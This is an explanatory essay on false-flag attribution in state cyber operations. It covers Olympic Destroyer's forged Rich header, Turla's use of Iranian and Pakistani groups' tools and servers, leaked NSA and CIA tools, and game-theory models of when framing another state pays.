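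That was a fair reading of the evidence, but these resemblances, which looked as weak as the others, pointed to the organisation that the US and British governments eventually blamed. An analyst who discounted every weak overlap would have rejected the correct clue along with the false ones.

Recorded Future handled the conflicting code overlaps well. On 14 February, five days after the attack, it reported that it had found "trivial but consistent" similarities to Lazarus malware, but it declined to attribute the worm to anyone. It warned that an analyst who accepts matches of only a few functions can make a coherent case for North Korea, China or Russia. It also suggested that the combination of unrelated overlaps might indicate a false flag. The three cases could not all be true, so most of the overlaps had to be coincidental or planted.

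### What a Rich header records

Kaspersky then found a much stronger link to Lazarus in the wiper's Rich header, the list of build tools that Microsoft's linker adds to Windows programs.

The header comes directly after the short DOS header at the start of the file. Kaspersky describes it as a series of pairs of four-byte numbers. The series opens with the marker "DanS" and some padding. Each later pair describes one tool. The first number combines the tool's identifier with its build number, and the second is the number of items the tool contributed. The block ends with the word "Rich" and a checksum.

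The linker also scrambles the block with XOR, an operation that restores the data when applied again with the same key. The key is the checksum, which is readable at the end of the block, so anyone can unscramble the block.

One decoded record in the wiper, for example, read 000A 1F6F followed by 0000000B, all in hexadecimal. The identifier 000A stands for the C compiler in Visual Studio 6, Microsoft's programming package from 1998. 1F6F is build 8047, and 0000000B is eleven. According to the record, this compiler produced eleven of the program's pieces.

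Two unrelated programs can easily share one such record, but the wiper's entire Rich header was identical to the one in a BlueNoroff sample.

### How Kaspersky exposed the forgery

Kaspersky's analysts tested the header against the rest of the program. The header described a C++ program with three source files, built with Visual Studio 6 and linked to some slightly newer Windows libraries. This accurately described the BlueNoroff sample.

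The header did not fit the wiper. The first sign was a reference to mscoree.dll, a Windows library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. This was odd but not decisive, because programmers can keep using an old package for years, and the newer libraries in BlueNoroff's own program show that its developers had done so.

The startup code showed that the header was forged. Before a Windows program runs the instructions its author wrote, it runs a short routine from the compiler's standard library. Kaspersky built test programs with several versions of Visual Studio and found the wiper's routine only in those built with Visual Studio 2010. A standard linker that included this routine would have recorded the 2010 tools in the header, but the header had no such record. It also recorded pieces built with Visual Studio 6 that the program did not contain.

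As a further test, the analysts reconstructed the wiper's source code from its machine code and compiled it with Visual Studio 2010. The new program was almost identical to the wiper, including the startup routine, but its header was completely different.

| Contribution to the program | Header found in the wiper | Header of Kaspersky's rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces compiled from C++ | 3 (Visual Studio 6) | 14 (Visual Studio 2010) |
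| Pieces compiled from C | 11 (Visual Studio 6) | 58 (Visual Studio 2010) |
| Pieces written in assembly language | 5 (Microsoft's assembler, version 6) | 8 (Visual Studio 2010) |
| Windows library items | 7 (Visual Studio 2003) | 11 (Visual Studio 2008) |
| Imports | 77 | 99 |

Kaspersky concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a sample of malware by BlueNoroff, a group known for robbing banks. An unusual tool might damage a header or leave it out, but it is very unlikely to insert another sample's exact header by accident.

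Rascagnères and Mercer reached the same conclusion, but they thought the forged header pointed to Visual Studio 2003, while Kaspersky thought it pointed to Visual Studio 6. The header contains records from both versions, which probably explains the difference. This difference doesn't affect the argument, because both teams agree that the attackers built the wiper with Visual Studio 2010.

Kaspersky also found a version of the wiper with a header that appeared genuine. Someone in France had uploaded it as olymp.exe to a file-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its build stamp was 10:42 GMT, more than an hour and a half after the worm had struck the Pyeongchang hotels. This version no longer waited an hour before shutting the computer down. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had changed it in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header again.

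The attackers could also have falsified the build stamp, but other evidence supports it. The file was uploaded three hours after the stamped time, so it existed by then. According to the 2020 US indictment, the attackers launched the wiper inside an Olympic IT contractor's network at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time (10:42 GMT). The sample therefore dates from after the hotel attack but in the middle of the wider operation. It is useful because it shows what the attackers' files looked like when nobody altered the header.

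None of this identified the attackers. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus could have framed itself with a sophisticated forgery that would take even more skill to expose. It thought this unlikely because attackers can hardly gauge how skilled researchers are, and analysts who missed the forgery would have blamed Lazarus. Kaspersky also saw no reason for North Korea to attack the ceremony, which Kim Jong-un's sister attended.

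### A perfect match with the wrong group

Kaspersky found the matching header with an in-house similarity system that compares new files with the company's collection. The system found a 100 per cent match between the wiper's build-tool fingerprint and known Lazarus components. The fingerprint matched no other file in the collection, clean or malicious.

The system had measured similarity correctly, because the two headers were identical. It would have been wrong to conclude that the two programs had the same author, because someone had copied the header from one file to the other, which the system could not detect. The copy was more misleading because only Lazarus had that fingerprint, so one copied block was enough to produce a perfect score for the group. If hundreds of groups had shared the fingerprint, a match would have been weak evidence for any one of them.

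Kaspersky's researchers caught the mistake because they saw no plausible motive for Lazarus, and the attackers' methods, including the password "123", didn't look like the group's work. Some of them therefore went back and compared the header with the code. Kaspersky's two articles describe the discovery slightly differently. In one, the match came as "a big shock" before sceptical colleagues reopened the question. In the other, the company noticed the overlap on 13 February and thought it too good to be true from the start. The company held back from naming Lazarus and published its refutation on 8 March.

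A system that sent its results straight into a database would have attributed the wiper to Lazarus. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) pointed out that if the United States had wrongly blamed North Korea, it could have led to sanctions or war. The forgery was exposed because the file contained a 2010 startup routine but its header listed no 2010 tools. Software can look for contradictions of that kind if its designers expect forged headers.

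In SecurityWeek's report, Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky compared the forgery to leaving another person's DNA at a crime scene. The attackers were counting on an investigator to check the Rich header, an obscure part of the file, and trust what was there. Rascagnères and Mercer note that most tools for comparing code ignore the Rich header, so the forgery would not have affected them. However, code comparison was also unreliable in this case, since it had produced the APT3 match.

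### From anonymous officials to an indictment

The first public accusation against Russia, which did not rely on the malware, came in late February 2018, when The Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed the GRU. According to the officials' account in South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'* (2018), the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers in early February and used North Korean IP addresses, among other tactics, to make the intrusion look North Korean. The article also quoted security experts who were unsure whether that access had caused the disruption at the ceremony.

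Nobody outside the government could check this, because the evidence was classified (Schneier, 2018, *Russians Hacked the Olympics*). Kaspersky complained that articles based on anonymous sources contained no verifiable information and only spread rumours. Its own evidence pointed weakly towards APT28, another group linked to the GRU. The attackers had used NordVPN, which hides a user's address, and the hosting service MonoVM. APT28 had also used both, but anyone can buy them with bitcoin. Kaspersky left open whether APT28 was taking revenge for Lazarus's earlier attempt to look Russian or somebody was framing APT28.

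The official accusation came two and a half years later, when a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers on 15 October 2020 in *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (US Department of Justice, 2020). The officers belonged to Unit 74455, which security companies call Sandworm. The indictment alleges that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. Sandworm was still destroying data in Ukraine in September 2025, according to *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026).

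The indictment alleges that in the months before the attack, members of the unit studied Lazarus's malware samples, system tools and wipers in order to imitate them. If that is true, it removes the doubt about intent that remains in most of the cases of planted text, where analysts have only the finished malware to work from. The indictment also alleges that Andrienko worked on an algorithm to hide certain features of the worm from investigators and antivirus software, so the unit was apparently hiding some of its own traces as well as imitating Lazarus.

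Other details connect the unit to the attack. One officer, Artem Ochichenko, allegedly created email accounts on 6 and 8 February for a campaign against the Olympic timekeepers, using some of the same infrastructure as the worm. At 2:23 p.m. Moscow time on 9 February, about 40 minutes after the wiper's launch, members of the unit allegedly logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of one of the timekeeping companies. They also used a Moscow server to follow reports of the attack. A forger would find it very hard to plant such evidence in a malware sample, because it concerns what people did and where.

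However, the indictment doesn't explain how investigators know any of this, including who observed the Moscow server or how anyone learned that officers had been studying Lazarus samples. It also doesn't mention the Rich header, so readers cannot match the alleged imitation with the forgery that Kaspersky found. The US Department of Justice's accompanying press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), thanks several foreign governments and four companies, including Google and Cisco, for their help. Some of the evidence may therefore have come from company records, since the attackers had sent many of their emails from Gmail accounts. The release also states that the charges are only accusations and that the defendants are presumed innocent.

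The indictment is less convincing on motive. It presents the campaign as a response to the International Olympic Committee's decision of 5 December 2017 to bar Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping. But by its own dates, the unit began preparing its deceptive emails in early November and the worm on 4 December. The officers may have been reacting to the wider doping scandal, which began in 2014, or expecting the ban. A grievance about doping also doesn't explain why they would frame North Korea in particular. Schneier suggested in 2018 that the choice made more sense as an attempt to disrupt relations between the two Koreas and the United States. The indictment gives only the simpler reason that the unit wanted to avoid being identified.

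The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) appeared on 19 October, the day the United States announced its charges. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that Unit 74455 was almost certainly responsible, and defined "almost certainly" as a probability of at least 95 per cent. It applied the same rating to nine operations, with no separate figure for the Olympics, and published no technical evidence for it. The British statement is also not fully independent support, because US officials thanked British intelligence in their press release for its help with the case. Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

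The two governments also describe the disguise differently. The British statement says the GRU posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The indictment mentions attempts to mimic "other hacking groups" but names only Lazarus. Britain may have secret evidence that the unit planted the Chinese clues. The public evidence doesn't show this, because shared use of Mimikatz is enough to explain the largest Chinese overlap, and nobody has publicly explained the APT10 function.

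## Deploying another group's malware and using its servers

Kaspersky recognised that the header in Olympic Destroyer was forged because it did not match the rest of the file. A group can avoid that kind of mismatch by installing malware that another group wrote, or by sending its commands through another group's servers. An analyst will find no contradiction in the file, because every trace in it is genuine. The analyst may correctly identify who wrote the malware and still blame the wrong group for the attack, because another group used it.

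Motives are also harder to judge, because a copied header serves only to mislead, while a stolen backdoor, a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely, also gives the group access to computers. Framing may be the aim or only a by-product, and the best guide is usually what the group gained from the tool besides confusion about who was responsible.

### Decoys for investigators

In November 2012 Turla, a group that the US government places inside Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), had infected a European victim with Wipbot, its usual first-stage malware. The victim became suspicious and called in an incident response team, which searched the system without taking it offline. According to Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, when Turla realised that the team was about to find it, it used Wipbot to install Quarian, a fairly rare Chinese program, then removed Wipbot and erased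 its tracks. The team spent many hours identifying Quarian and tracing its servers, and assumed that a Chinese group was responsible.

Turla could not use Quarian to spy, because the malware reported to servers in Beijing that Turla did not control. If those servers were still running, Turla may have given their owners access to the victim. Misdirection is the only plausible purpose, though Turla may not have cared whether China in particular took the blame. It wanted to keep the investigators busy while it left, and any unfamiliar malware with a large network of servers behind it would have done that. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade don't name the victim or explain how they learned who installed Quarian, so outsiders cannot check their account.

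Cloud Atlas used a similar decoy on researchers. The group delivered its malware in stages, and researchers ran the early samples on their own machines, hoping to receive the next stage. Several times they received an implant from outside the group's usual toolkit. It resembled malware that analysts traditionally consider Chinese, and the domain it was meant to contact was inactive. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade believe the operators had recognised the researchers' machines in their logs. An implant that cannot reach its server is useless for spying, so the operators probably sent it to confuse the researchers. But the group's other clues pointed to several different countries, so this one looks more like another attempt to confuse than a serious attempt to frame China.

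The decoy would also be hard to label in a malware collection used to train a classifier. Labelling it by source would attribute it to Cloud Atlas, which used it, while labelling it by code would attribute it to a Chinese group, which may have written it.

TigerMilk, an unidentified group, attacked Peruvian military and government institutions in 2015. It signed every backdoor with a stolen digital certificate that Stuxnet's developers had also used for their worm, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Windows uses such certificates to check who published a program, but this one had expired in June 2010, long before TigerMilk built its malware, so it could not get the backdoors past those checks. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could not explain how TigerMilk had obtained the certificate, and could imagine no reason for using it except to cast blame on the Stuxnet team. If so, TigerMilk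 imitated that team poorly, because its malware was clumsy enough to make computers unstable.

### Turla's use of Iranian tools and servers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in late 2017 that Turla was using two malicious tools, Neuron and Nautilus. On 21 October 2019 it published a correction with the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), both tools were very likely Iranian in origin, and the people behind them almost certainly did not know that Turla was using them.

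Turla planted its own malware on machines that an Iranian group used to run its operations. It took files and keystroke logs, which gave it lists of the group's current victims, passwords for the group's servers and the code it needed to build its own copies of Neuron. It tested the stolen tools on computers it already controlled through its own Snake malware, then installed them on new victims' computers.

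Turla also took over access that the Iranians already had. It logged in to their Poison Frog control panels, which they used to direct infected computers, and ordered those computers to download more tools. It searched the internet for hacked web servers where the Iranians had left a web shell, a small script that runs commands sent to it. The script accepted only encrypted commands, but Turla had the keys.

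According to the advisory, Turla looked for the web shell in at least 35 countries. One recovered log file covered more than 3,500 internet addresses, with notes such as "MAY BE SHELL" beside the promising ones. Fewer countries had victims. British officials said that Turla had used the Iranian tools and servers to break into organisations in at least 20 countries over 18 months, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Dismisses Russian Reports Group Hijacked Iranian Spying Operation* (2019). Moscow called the press reports an "unsavory" interpretation of the advisory.

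Investigators uncovered the theft by checking which addresses had connected to the implants. Servers linked to Turla had installed and run some of them, while addresses that researchers associated with Iranian groups had connected to others. In some cases an Iranian address had installed an implant and Turla had connected to it later. That pattern alone would also fit two groups working together. The best evidence against cooperation is that Turla scanned for the Iranians' web shells, because a partner could have asked where they were.

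The advisory describes Neuron's developers only as Iranian. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), a US government notice, identifies them as APT34, citing the security company Symantec. But Symantec had linked APT34 to the Poison Frog panel and had treated Neuron as Turla's own program. The notice may still be right, but Symantec's article doesn't support that identification.

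### Whether Turla wanted to frame Iran

Four months before the advisory, Symantec's *Waterbug* (the company's name for Turla) described part of the operation, an attack on one organisation in the Middle East. APT34 had been in the organisation's network since at least November 2017. On 11 January 2018 a Turla tool appeared on one of its computers. The next day that computer downloaded a heavily modified copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing program, from an APT34 server.

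Symantec concluded that the modified copy was Turla's, partly because of its packer, the code that wraps a program to disguise it. Symantec believed only Turla used this packer, because the installer for Neuron had the same one. That argument weakened when the NCSC attributed Neuron to Iran. The conclusion still holds because the NCSC and NSA also found that Turla had logged in to Poison Frog panels and used them to deliver tools.

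Symantec left open whether Turla meant to leave a false flag, wanted a way in, or had found APT34's intrusion by chance and used it to cause confusion. On 12 January Turla had also attacked two other computers in the same network without using APT34's servers, and one of those computers showed no sign of APT34. A group that wanted Iran to take the blame is unlikely to have done that. Wanting a way in is a better explanation, since leaked documents showed that the Poison Frog panel was easy to break into. But a Turla tool was already on the first computer a day before the download from APT34's server, and Symantec did not see how it got there.

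The scanning described in the advisory is stronger evidence that Turla wanted access, because searching thousands of addresses for another group's web shell could provide a way in but would not make Iran look guilty. Turla's use of Neuron on new victims is different, because Turla had good malware of its own. Neuron may have been useful because its discovery would not expose Snake and would lead investigators to suspect Iran. BusinessLIVE's *Russian group hijacked Iranian cyber unit ‘to hack global targets’* (2019) quotes Paul Chichester, a senior NCSC official, as saying that Turla wanted to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them".

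There is little sign that Turla got Iran blamed, if that was its aim. British officials told reporters that they knew of no public incident wrongly blamed on Iran because of the operation. The known mistake was attributing Iranian malware to Turla. The NCSC published a warning in January 2018 titled "Turla group update Neuron malware", and Symantec was still calling Neuron a Turla program in June 2019. A classifier trained on those labels would have learned to attribute Iranian code to Russia.

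### A Pakistani group's servers

Turla continued to borrow from other groups. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, had been breaking into the command-and-control servers of a Pakistan-based espionage group since November 2022. Microsoft calls that group Storm-0156, and it overlaps with a group other companies call Transparent Tribe or APT36.

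Microsoft does not know how Turla first got into these servers. Once inside, Turla installed its own backdoors on them and used the Pakistani group's malware to reach that group's victims. In August 2024, for example, Turla took over a backdoor that the Pakistani group had installed in March and used it to download Turla's own malware. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, confirmed the connection by observing traffic from the Pakistani group's servers to known Turla servers.

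Turla treated the Pakistani group's two main target countries differently. In Afghanistan, it used the Pakistani backdoors to install its own on government devices, including those of the foreign ministry and the intelligence directorate. In India, it mostly stayed on the Pakistani group's servers, some of which held files stolen from Indian military and defence institutions. Microsoft saw Turla use a Pakistani backdoor to install its own malware on a target's desktop computer in India only once.

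That difference is evidence against framing as the main aim. Indian investigators already expect Pakistani spies, so India would be the obvious place to frame Pakistan, yet Turla mostly avoided infecting computers there. Taking files from the servers gave it the intelligence without leaving anything on victims' machines for investigators to find. Microsoft suggests other reasons for the difference, such as Russian political considerations, a division of territory within the FSB, or gaps in its own data.

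Microsoft judges that Turla uses other groups' tools and servers "exclusively" for espionage, which rules out sabotage but not disguise. The Pakistani group often used a renamed copy of a legitimate Windows program to load its malware from a file named DUser.dll. Turla used the same program and gave its own file the same name, which Microsoft thinks may have been an attempt to pass as the Pakistani group. However, Turla often put its files in a separate folder, and the loading method works just as well for a group that isn't trying to impersonate another.

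Microsoft counts at least six groups, including criminals, whose tools or servers Turla used in seven years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists two cases from 2022, one involving malware named Andromeda and the other a backdoor belonging to a Kazakhstan-based group. Microsoft also reports that Turla has used other groups' tools against targets in Ukraine since January 2024. Using another group's malware and servers saves effort, but the other group has chosen the victims, and if it is careless it may attract investigators who then find Turla as well. A group mainly interested in framing others would mind that last risk less, because it would want investigators to find the other group's malware.

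### When code no longer identifies its owner

Intelligence agencies call collecting information from another service's hacking "fourth-party collection", and Western agencies do it too. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017), both then at Kaspersky, argued in *Walking in your enemy's shadow* that the practice undermines the way analysts attribute malware. Their paper came out two years before the advisory on Turla.

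Analysts usually assume that only one group has code that has never been public, so they attribute new samples containing it to that group. But an agency that breaks into the group's servers may steal the source code. It could then copy some of the functions into its own malware, or run an entire operation with the stolen code from new servers. The old and new samples would still be related, but analysts could no longer infer that the same people had used them.

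Guerrero-Saade and Raiu defend code comparison as a way of sorting samples, and object only when analysts treat the result as proof of who carried out an attack. They also don't want analysts to suspect a false flag in every campaign.

Kaspersky has better evidence that espionage groups break into each other's systems than that they frame each other by using each other's malware and servers. On a server belonging to the espionage group NetTraveler, Kaspersky found a backdoor that the group's own operators had no reason to install, since they already controlled the machine. Somebody else was apparently using it to watch the group or steal from it, but nobody knows who. Two other espionage groups, DarkHotel and ScarCruft, used the same hacked website. Kaspersky and other researchers at first mistook them for one group, but differences in their methods and victims later showed that they were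 separate. ScarCruft may have used the website because it was useful, not to frame DarkHotel.

The case that looks most like framing involved Crouching Yeti. In March 2014, Kaspersky found that someone had added an invisible image to the group's control panel, probably to identify the operators when they logged in. The image loaded from an address in China that seemed to belong to another hacked server. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu think the address was most likely a crude false flag in case anyone found the image, but the intruder could equally have used whatever hacked server was available.

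The hardest part of their argument to answer is that outsiders have no way to notice a theft that is kept private. Guerrero-Saade told The Intercept (2017) that if a superpower stole all of DarkHotel's code and took over its servers, researchers would never hear about it, and the thief could imitate DarkHotel perfectly. He also said that a convincing imitation would need the same servers and the same behaviour inside a victim's network, as well as the same code, because analysts look for anything that doesn't fit. Turla's borrowings fit both points. Investigators recognised them because Turla also used its own servers and malware, so a more careful thief might still be hidden behind another group's name.

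### Leaked tools and WannaCry

WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, reused another group's tool without trying to frame that group. It moved from computer to computer using an exploit stolen from the NSA and published by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The exploit let it infect far more machines, and there is no sign that its developers wanted anyone to blame the United States. Because the leak was public, the exploit did not mislead investigators, who linked WannaCry to Lazarus through other code it shared with that group's earlier malware.

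WannaCry contained code from two sources, and the NSA's exploit was the more distinctive until it leaked. After that it was almost useless as evidence of authorship, because anyone could download it. Turla also used leaked NSA tools, and Symantec found that it had combined four of them in a single program. An analyst or a classifier needs the date a tool became public to decide how much weight to give it. No such date is available for a tool that one agency has secretly stolen from another.

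Commercial spyware has leaked too. In 2015 someone published the source code of HackingTeam, an Italian company that sold surveillance software mainly to governments and police forces. Kaspersky later found the company's spyware in attacks on foreign ministries, think tanks and Ukrainian targets. The samples contained a customer number, which HackingTeam used to trace leaked copies back to the buyer, but this number belonged to a licence for sales demonstrations. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu inferred that the attackers were not customers and had probably compiled the leaked code themselves, which is much cheaper than buying the product. An analyst who looked only at the code would have searched for a government customer.

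In January 2023, The Hacker News reported that unidentified attackers had built a new backdoor based on Hive, a CIA tool whose source code WikiLeaks had published in 2017.

### The CIA's Umbrage library

Hive came from the same series of leaks as the Marble files and the documents about the CIA's Umbrage unit. WikiLeaks started the series on 7 March 2017 with 8,761 documents and files. There is now little doubt that the material came from the CIA, because a US court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to prison for the leak.

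WikiLeaks claimed that Umbrage kept a library of techniques "stolen" from malware produced in other states, including Russia, and that the CIA could use it to leave those groups' fingerprints on its own attacks. Many newspapers repeated the claim, including The Independent in *WikiLeaks files detail CIA 'UMBRAGE' project* (Griffin, 2017). Security specialists were more sceptical. Schneier (2017), in *WikiLeaks Releases CIA Hacking Tools*, quoted WikiLeaks' claim and wrote that he was not convinced the documents supported it.

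The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Files Show the CIA Repurposing Hacking Code to Save Time* (2017) makes the fullest case that the CIA built the library to save time, not to frame other groups. According to the documents, the library was meant to provide "functional code snippets that can be rapidly combined into custom solutions". CIA programmers seem to have written their own snippets to do what other people's malware did. To frame a particular group, they would have needed to copy code that only that group used.

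The sources the documents mention are not exclusive to any state either. They include DarkComet, a remote-control program that anyone could once download, and the commercial disk-wiping tool RawDisk. Robert Graham, head of the security company Errata Security, told The Intercept that Russian, Chinese and American hackers all take the same public code and adapt it. In July 2017 WikiLeaks itself released reports that a contractor had written for the library, and said they were partly based on public documents by security researchers and companies.

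The Intercept also looked for instructions on blaming Russia and found none. The files did contain advice on avoiding attribution, such as encrypting strings and removing build times, but its purpose was to hide the CIA's own traces. The lack of instructions is weaker evidence than the library's stated purpose, because the leak was incomplete and an agency might keep plans for deception elsewhere. Later that year, a former CIA official told The Intercept that the agency runs a kind of cyber false flag to hide its identity, but not to blame anyone else. The official was anonymous, and a former employee might say this even if it were false.

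The documents WikiLeaks published are better explained by a wish to save work than by a plan to imitate other groups. A programmer could still use the library to imitate someone, but rewritten snippets are a poor way to fool an analyst who compares code, because they keep little of the original. They could more easily mislead an analyst who looks at techniques, even unintentionally. For example, a CIA program that erased disks with RawDisk might have made an analyst think of the groups that attacked Sony or Aramco.

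## When framing another state pays, and how often it happens

Forging another country's traces takes more work than removing one's own, and any mistake in the forgery gives investigators more evidence. A state that could simply hide therefore needs a reason to frame another. Researchers have studied these reasons using game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best move depends on what the others do.

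### When a victim blames somebody

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which player A can attack player B. If A attacks, A gains G, B loses L, and B decides whether to blame A.

Much depends on whether A is "vulnerable", meaning that blame can hurt it, either because B can strike back or because exposure would damage A politically. If B blames a vulnerable attacker, A loses l and B gains g. If B blames an attacker it cannot hurt, B looks weak and pays a cost C. Silence has a cost too, n, because the public expects a response. B may not know whether A is vulnerable, and then it has only an estimate, v, of the probability. On average, blaming A is worth vg − (1 − v)C to B, and silence is worth −n, so B should blame A when

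v > (C − n) / (g + C)

If C is 6, n is 2 and g is 4, B blames A when it puts the chance that A is vulnerable above 40 per cent. If a public outcry raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A government under pressure will therefore accuse on weaker grounds, which helps anyone who has planted evidence against A.

A victim that knows A's position also loses by staying silent, and usually loses more than it would by blaming A. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Washington blamed Russia for the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would work on Moscow.

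An attacker that blame cannot hurt should always attack, however good the victim is at attribution. A vulnerable attacker facing an unsure victim should attack if the probability that the victim knows the truth is below G/l, where G is the attacker's gain from the attack and l is its loss from being blamed. The paper concludes that a victim rarely gains by improving its own attribution, and does better by reducing the attacker's gain or increasing its loss from blame.

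They use "false flag" differently, to mean a victim accusing A while knowing that A is innocent, and they leave that case out. They consider planted evidence only when they ask whether a third party can break the peace between A and B. B must first believe that A attacked it and find blaming A worthwhile. A is then the injured party and decides by the same calculation whether to hit back. A framer who wants the two to fight fails if either one holds back.

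Blaming the wrong party can still make sense if that party controls the culprit. In 2008, after a different group had fired rockets, Israel warned Hamas that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from Gaza, which Hamas governed. Hamas could restrain that group, but a framed government cannot restrain a foreign agency that is impersonating it.

A false flag is meant to influence which suspect B blames, but the model has only one suspect, so B never makes that choice.

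### Hiding behind the prime suspect

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model a defender facing several suspects. At most one suspect gets an opportunity to attack, and that suspect decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents everything it can learn about the incident, including the target, the server locations and the language and style of the code. It may punish one suspect, several or none.

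An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. The defender loses K when it is attacked. It gains y by punishing the guilty party, but punishing an innocent one gives it y − 1, which is a loss. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, given the signal, punishing the suspect is worth y − (1 − β). The defender therefore punishes when β is greater than 1 − y. If y is a quarter, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

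A defender can make three kinds of error. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges. It can mistake harmless activity for an attack, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018, when the "Russian" intruders in its voter database were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. Or it can detect a real attack but suspect the wrong attacker, which is the error a framer wants.

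The central result is that one aggressive state makes it safer for all the others to attack. Suppose a trace appears in 80 per cent of North Korea's attacks and Russia forges it in 40 per cent of its own. If the two attack equally often, an attack with the trace has a two-thirds probability of coming from North Korea and a one-third probability of coming from Russia. If North Korea attacks four times as often as Russia, the probability for Russia falls to one ninth, even though its forgery has not improved. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more.

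They then let one attacker imitate the others and ask which state it would choose. Other things being equal, it imitates a state more often if that state attacks more, if its attacks are easier to detect or identify, or if it is easier to copy. A trace of a notorious state with a recognisable style is more convincing than a trace of a state that seldom attacks or leaves little behind. Russia's use of North Korean and Iranian disguises fits this prediction, but those cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it. TigerMilk, which signed its malware with Stuxnet's certificate, fits badly, because the Stuxnet team was not an obvious suspect for an attack on Peru.

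Imitating the same country repeatedly also becomes less effective. The more often Russia poses as North Korea, the more a defender who knows this will suspect Russia on seeing North Korean traces. In the model, an imitator therefore has a reason to vary which country it imitates.

### How better detection can help a framer

Better information can make the defender worse off. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. A third of Israeli attacks go unnoticed and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Iran punishes a suspect only if Iran is more than 75 per cent sure that it attacked.

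Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. Because Saudi-looking traces are now weak evidence of a Saudi attack, Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia for them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which makes Israeli-looking traces less reliable as well, so Iran stops punishing Israel too.

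| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli | 76 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Chance that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Does Iran retaliate? | Yes, after either trace | Never |
| Share of its opportunities in which Israel attacks | 80 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Share of its opportunities in which Saudi Arabia attacks | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |

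Nobody forges anything in this example, but the result would be the same if Israel had planted Saudi traces in the attacks that Iran newly detects. A false flag can work by making the defender too unsure to punish anyone, even if it doesn't fool the defender into punishing the wrong state.

In another example, American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They can sometimes find it, and when they do, they are certain that North Korea is responsible. But an attack from North Korean servers without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often in those cases. As a result, North Korea attacks in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

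Reducing false alarms always helps the defender, and so does detecting more attacks, provided that the defender correctly identifies who was behind the new ones. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky also show that if a type of evidence is too weak to make the defender punish an attacker, the defender does better to miss that attacker's attacks than to detect them and add them to the other ambiguous cases. They therefore advise governments to retaliate firmly after clear evidence and to hold back after ambiguous evidence. Their essay for a wider audience, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), opens with the theft of fighter-jet plans in an intrusion that seems to come from China but that others could have staged.

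These models clarify the incentives, but nobody can measure most of the quantities in them. Edwards and colleagues admit that finding reasonable values is "clearly challenging" for policymakers. Rid and Buchanan, two war-studies scholars who published an influential article on attribution in 2015, are harsher. They accuse an earlier paper on cyber conflict of "faux-precision". Robert Axelrod co-wrote that paper and also the 2017 blame game. Their objection applies most strongly to any attempt to calculate a probability of attack from the formulas, and less to results that don't depend on particular numbers, such as the finding that a disguise wears out.

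### What a framer may want

Framing another state benefits an attacker only if the victim notices the attack. A spy who expects to stay hidden gains little from a false flag, except as insurance, whereas an attacker who wipes computers during a televised ceremony can be sure of an investigation. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, the only benefit of framing is escaping punishment, but real attackers may have other aims.

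An attacker might frame a rival state to get it punished. Baliga and colleagues' model excludes this motive because its attackers don't care whether other attackers suffer. A wrong suspicion can bring a government close to using force. In 1998 intruders broke into American military networks through Abu Dhabi while Washington was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Nobody had framed Iraq, but the timing led the Pentagon to suspect it. The Pentagon sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it found that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A framer would have to cause enough damage to provoke retaliation, which would also attract the most thorough investigation. No case in the previous sections contains good evidence that the attackers wanted a war or a reprisal.

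Delay is a more modest aim and easier to achieve. Rid and Buchanan note that political events can move faster than an investigation, and that even the best teams struggle with a well-executed operation when time is short. A forgery that analysts expose after a month has still worked if the victim's government had to decide within a week. Turla's Chinese decoy worked this way on a small scale, keeping investigators busy while the group left the network.

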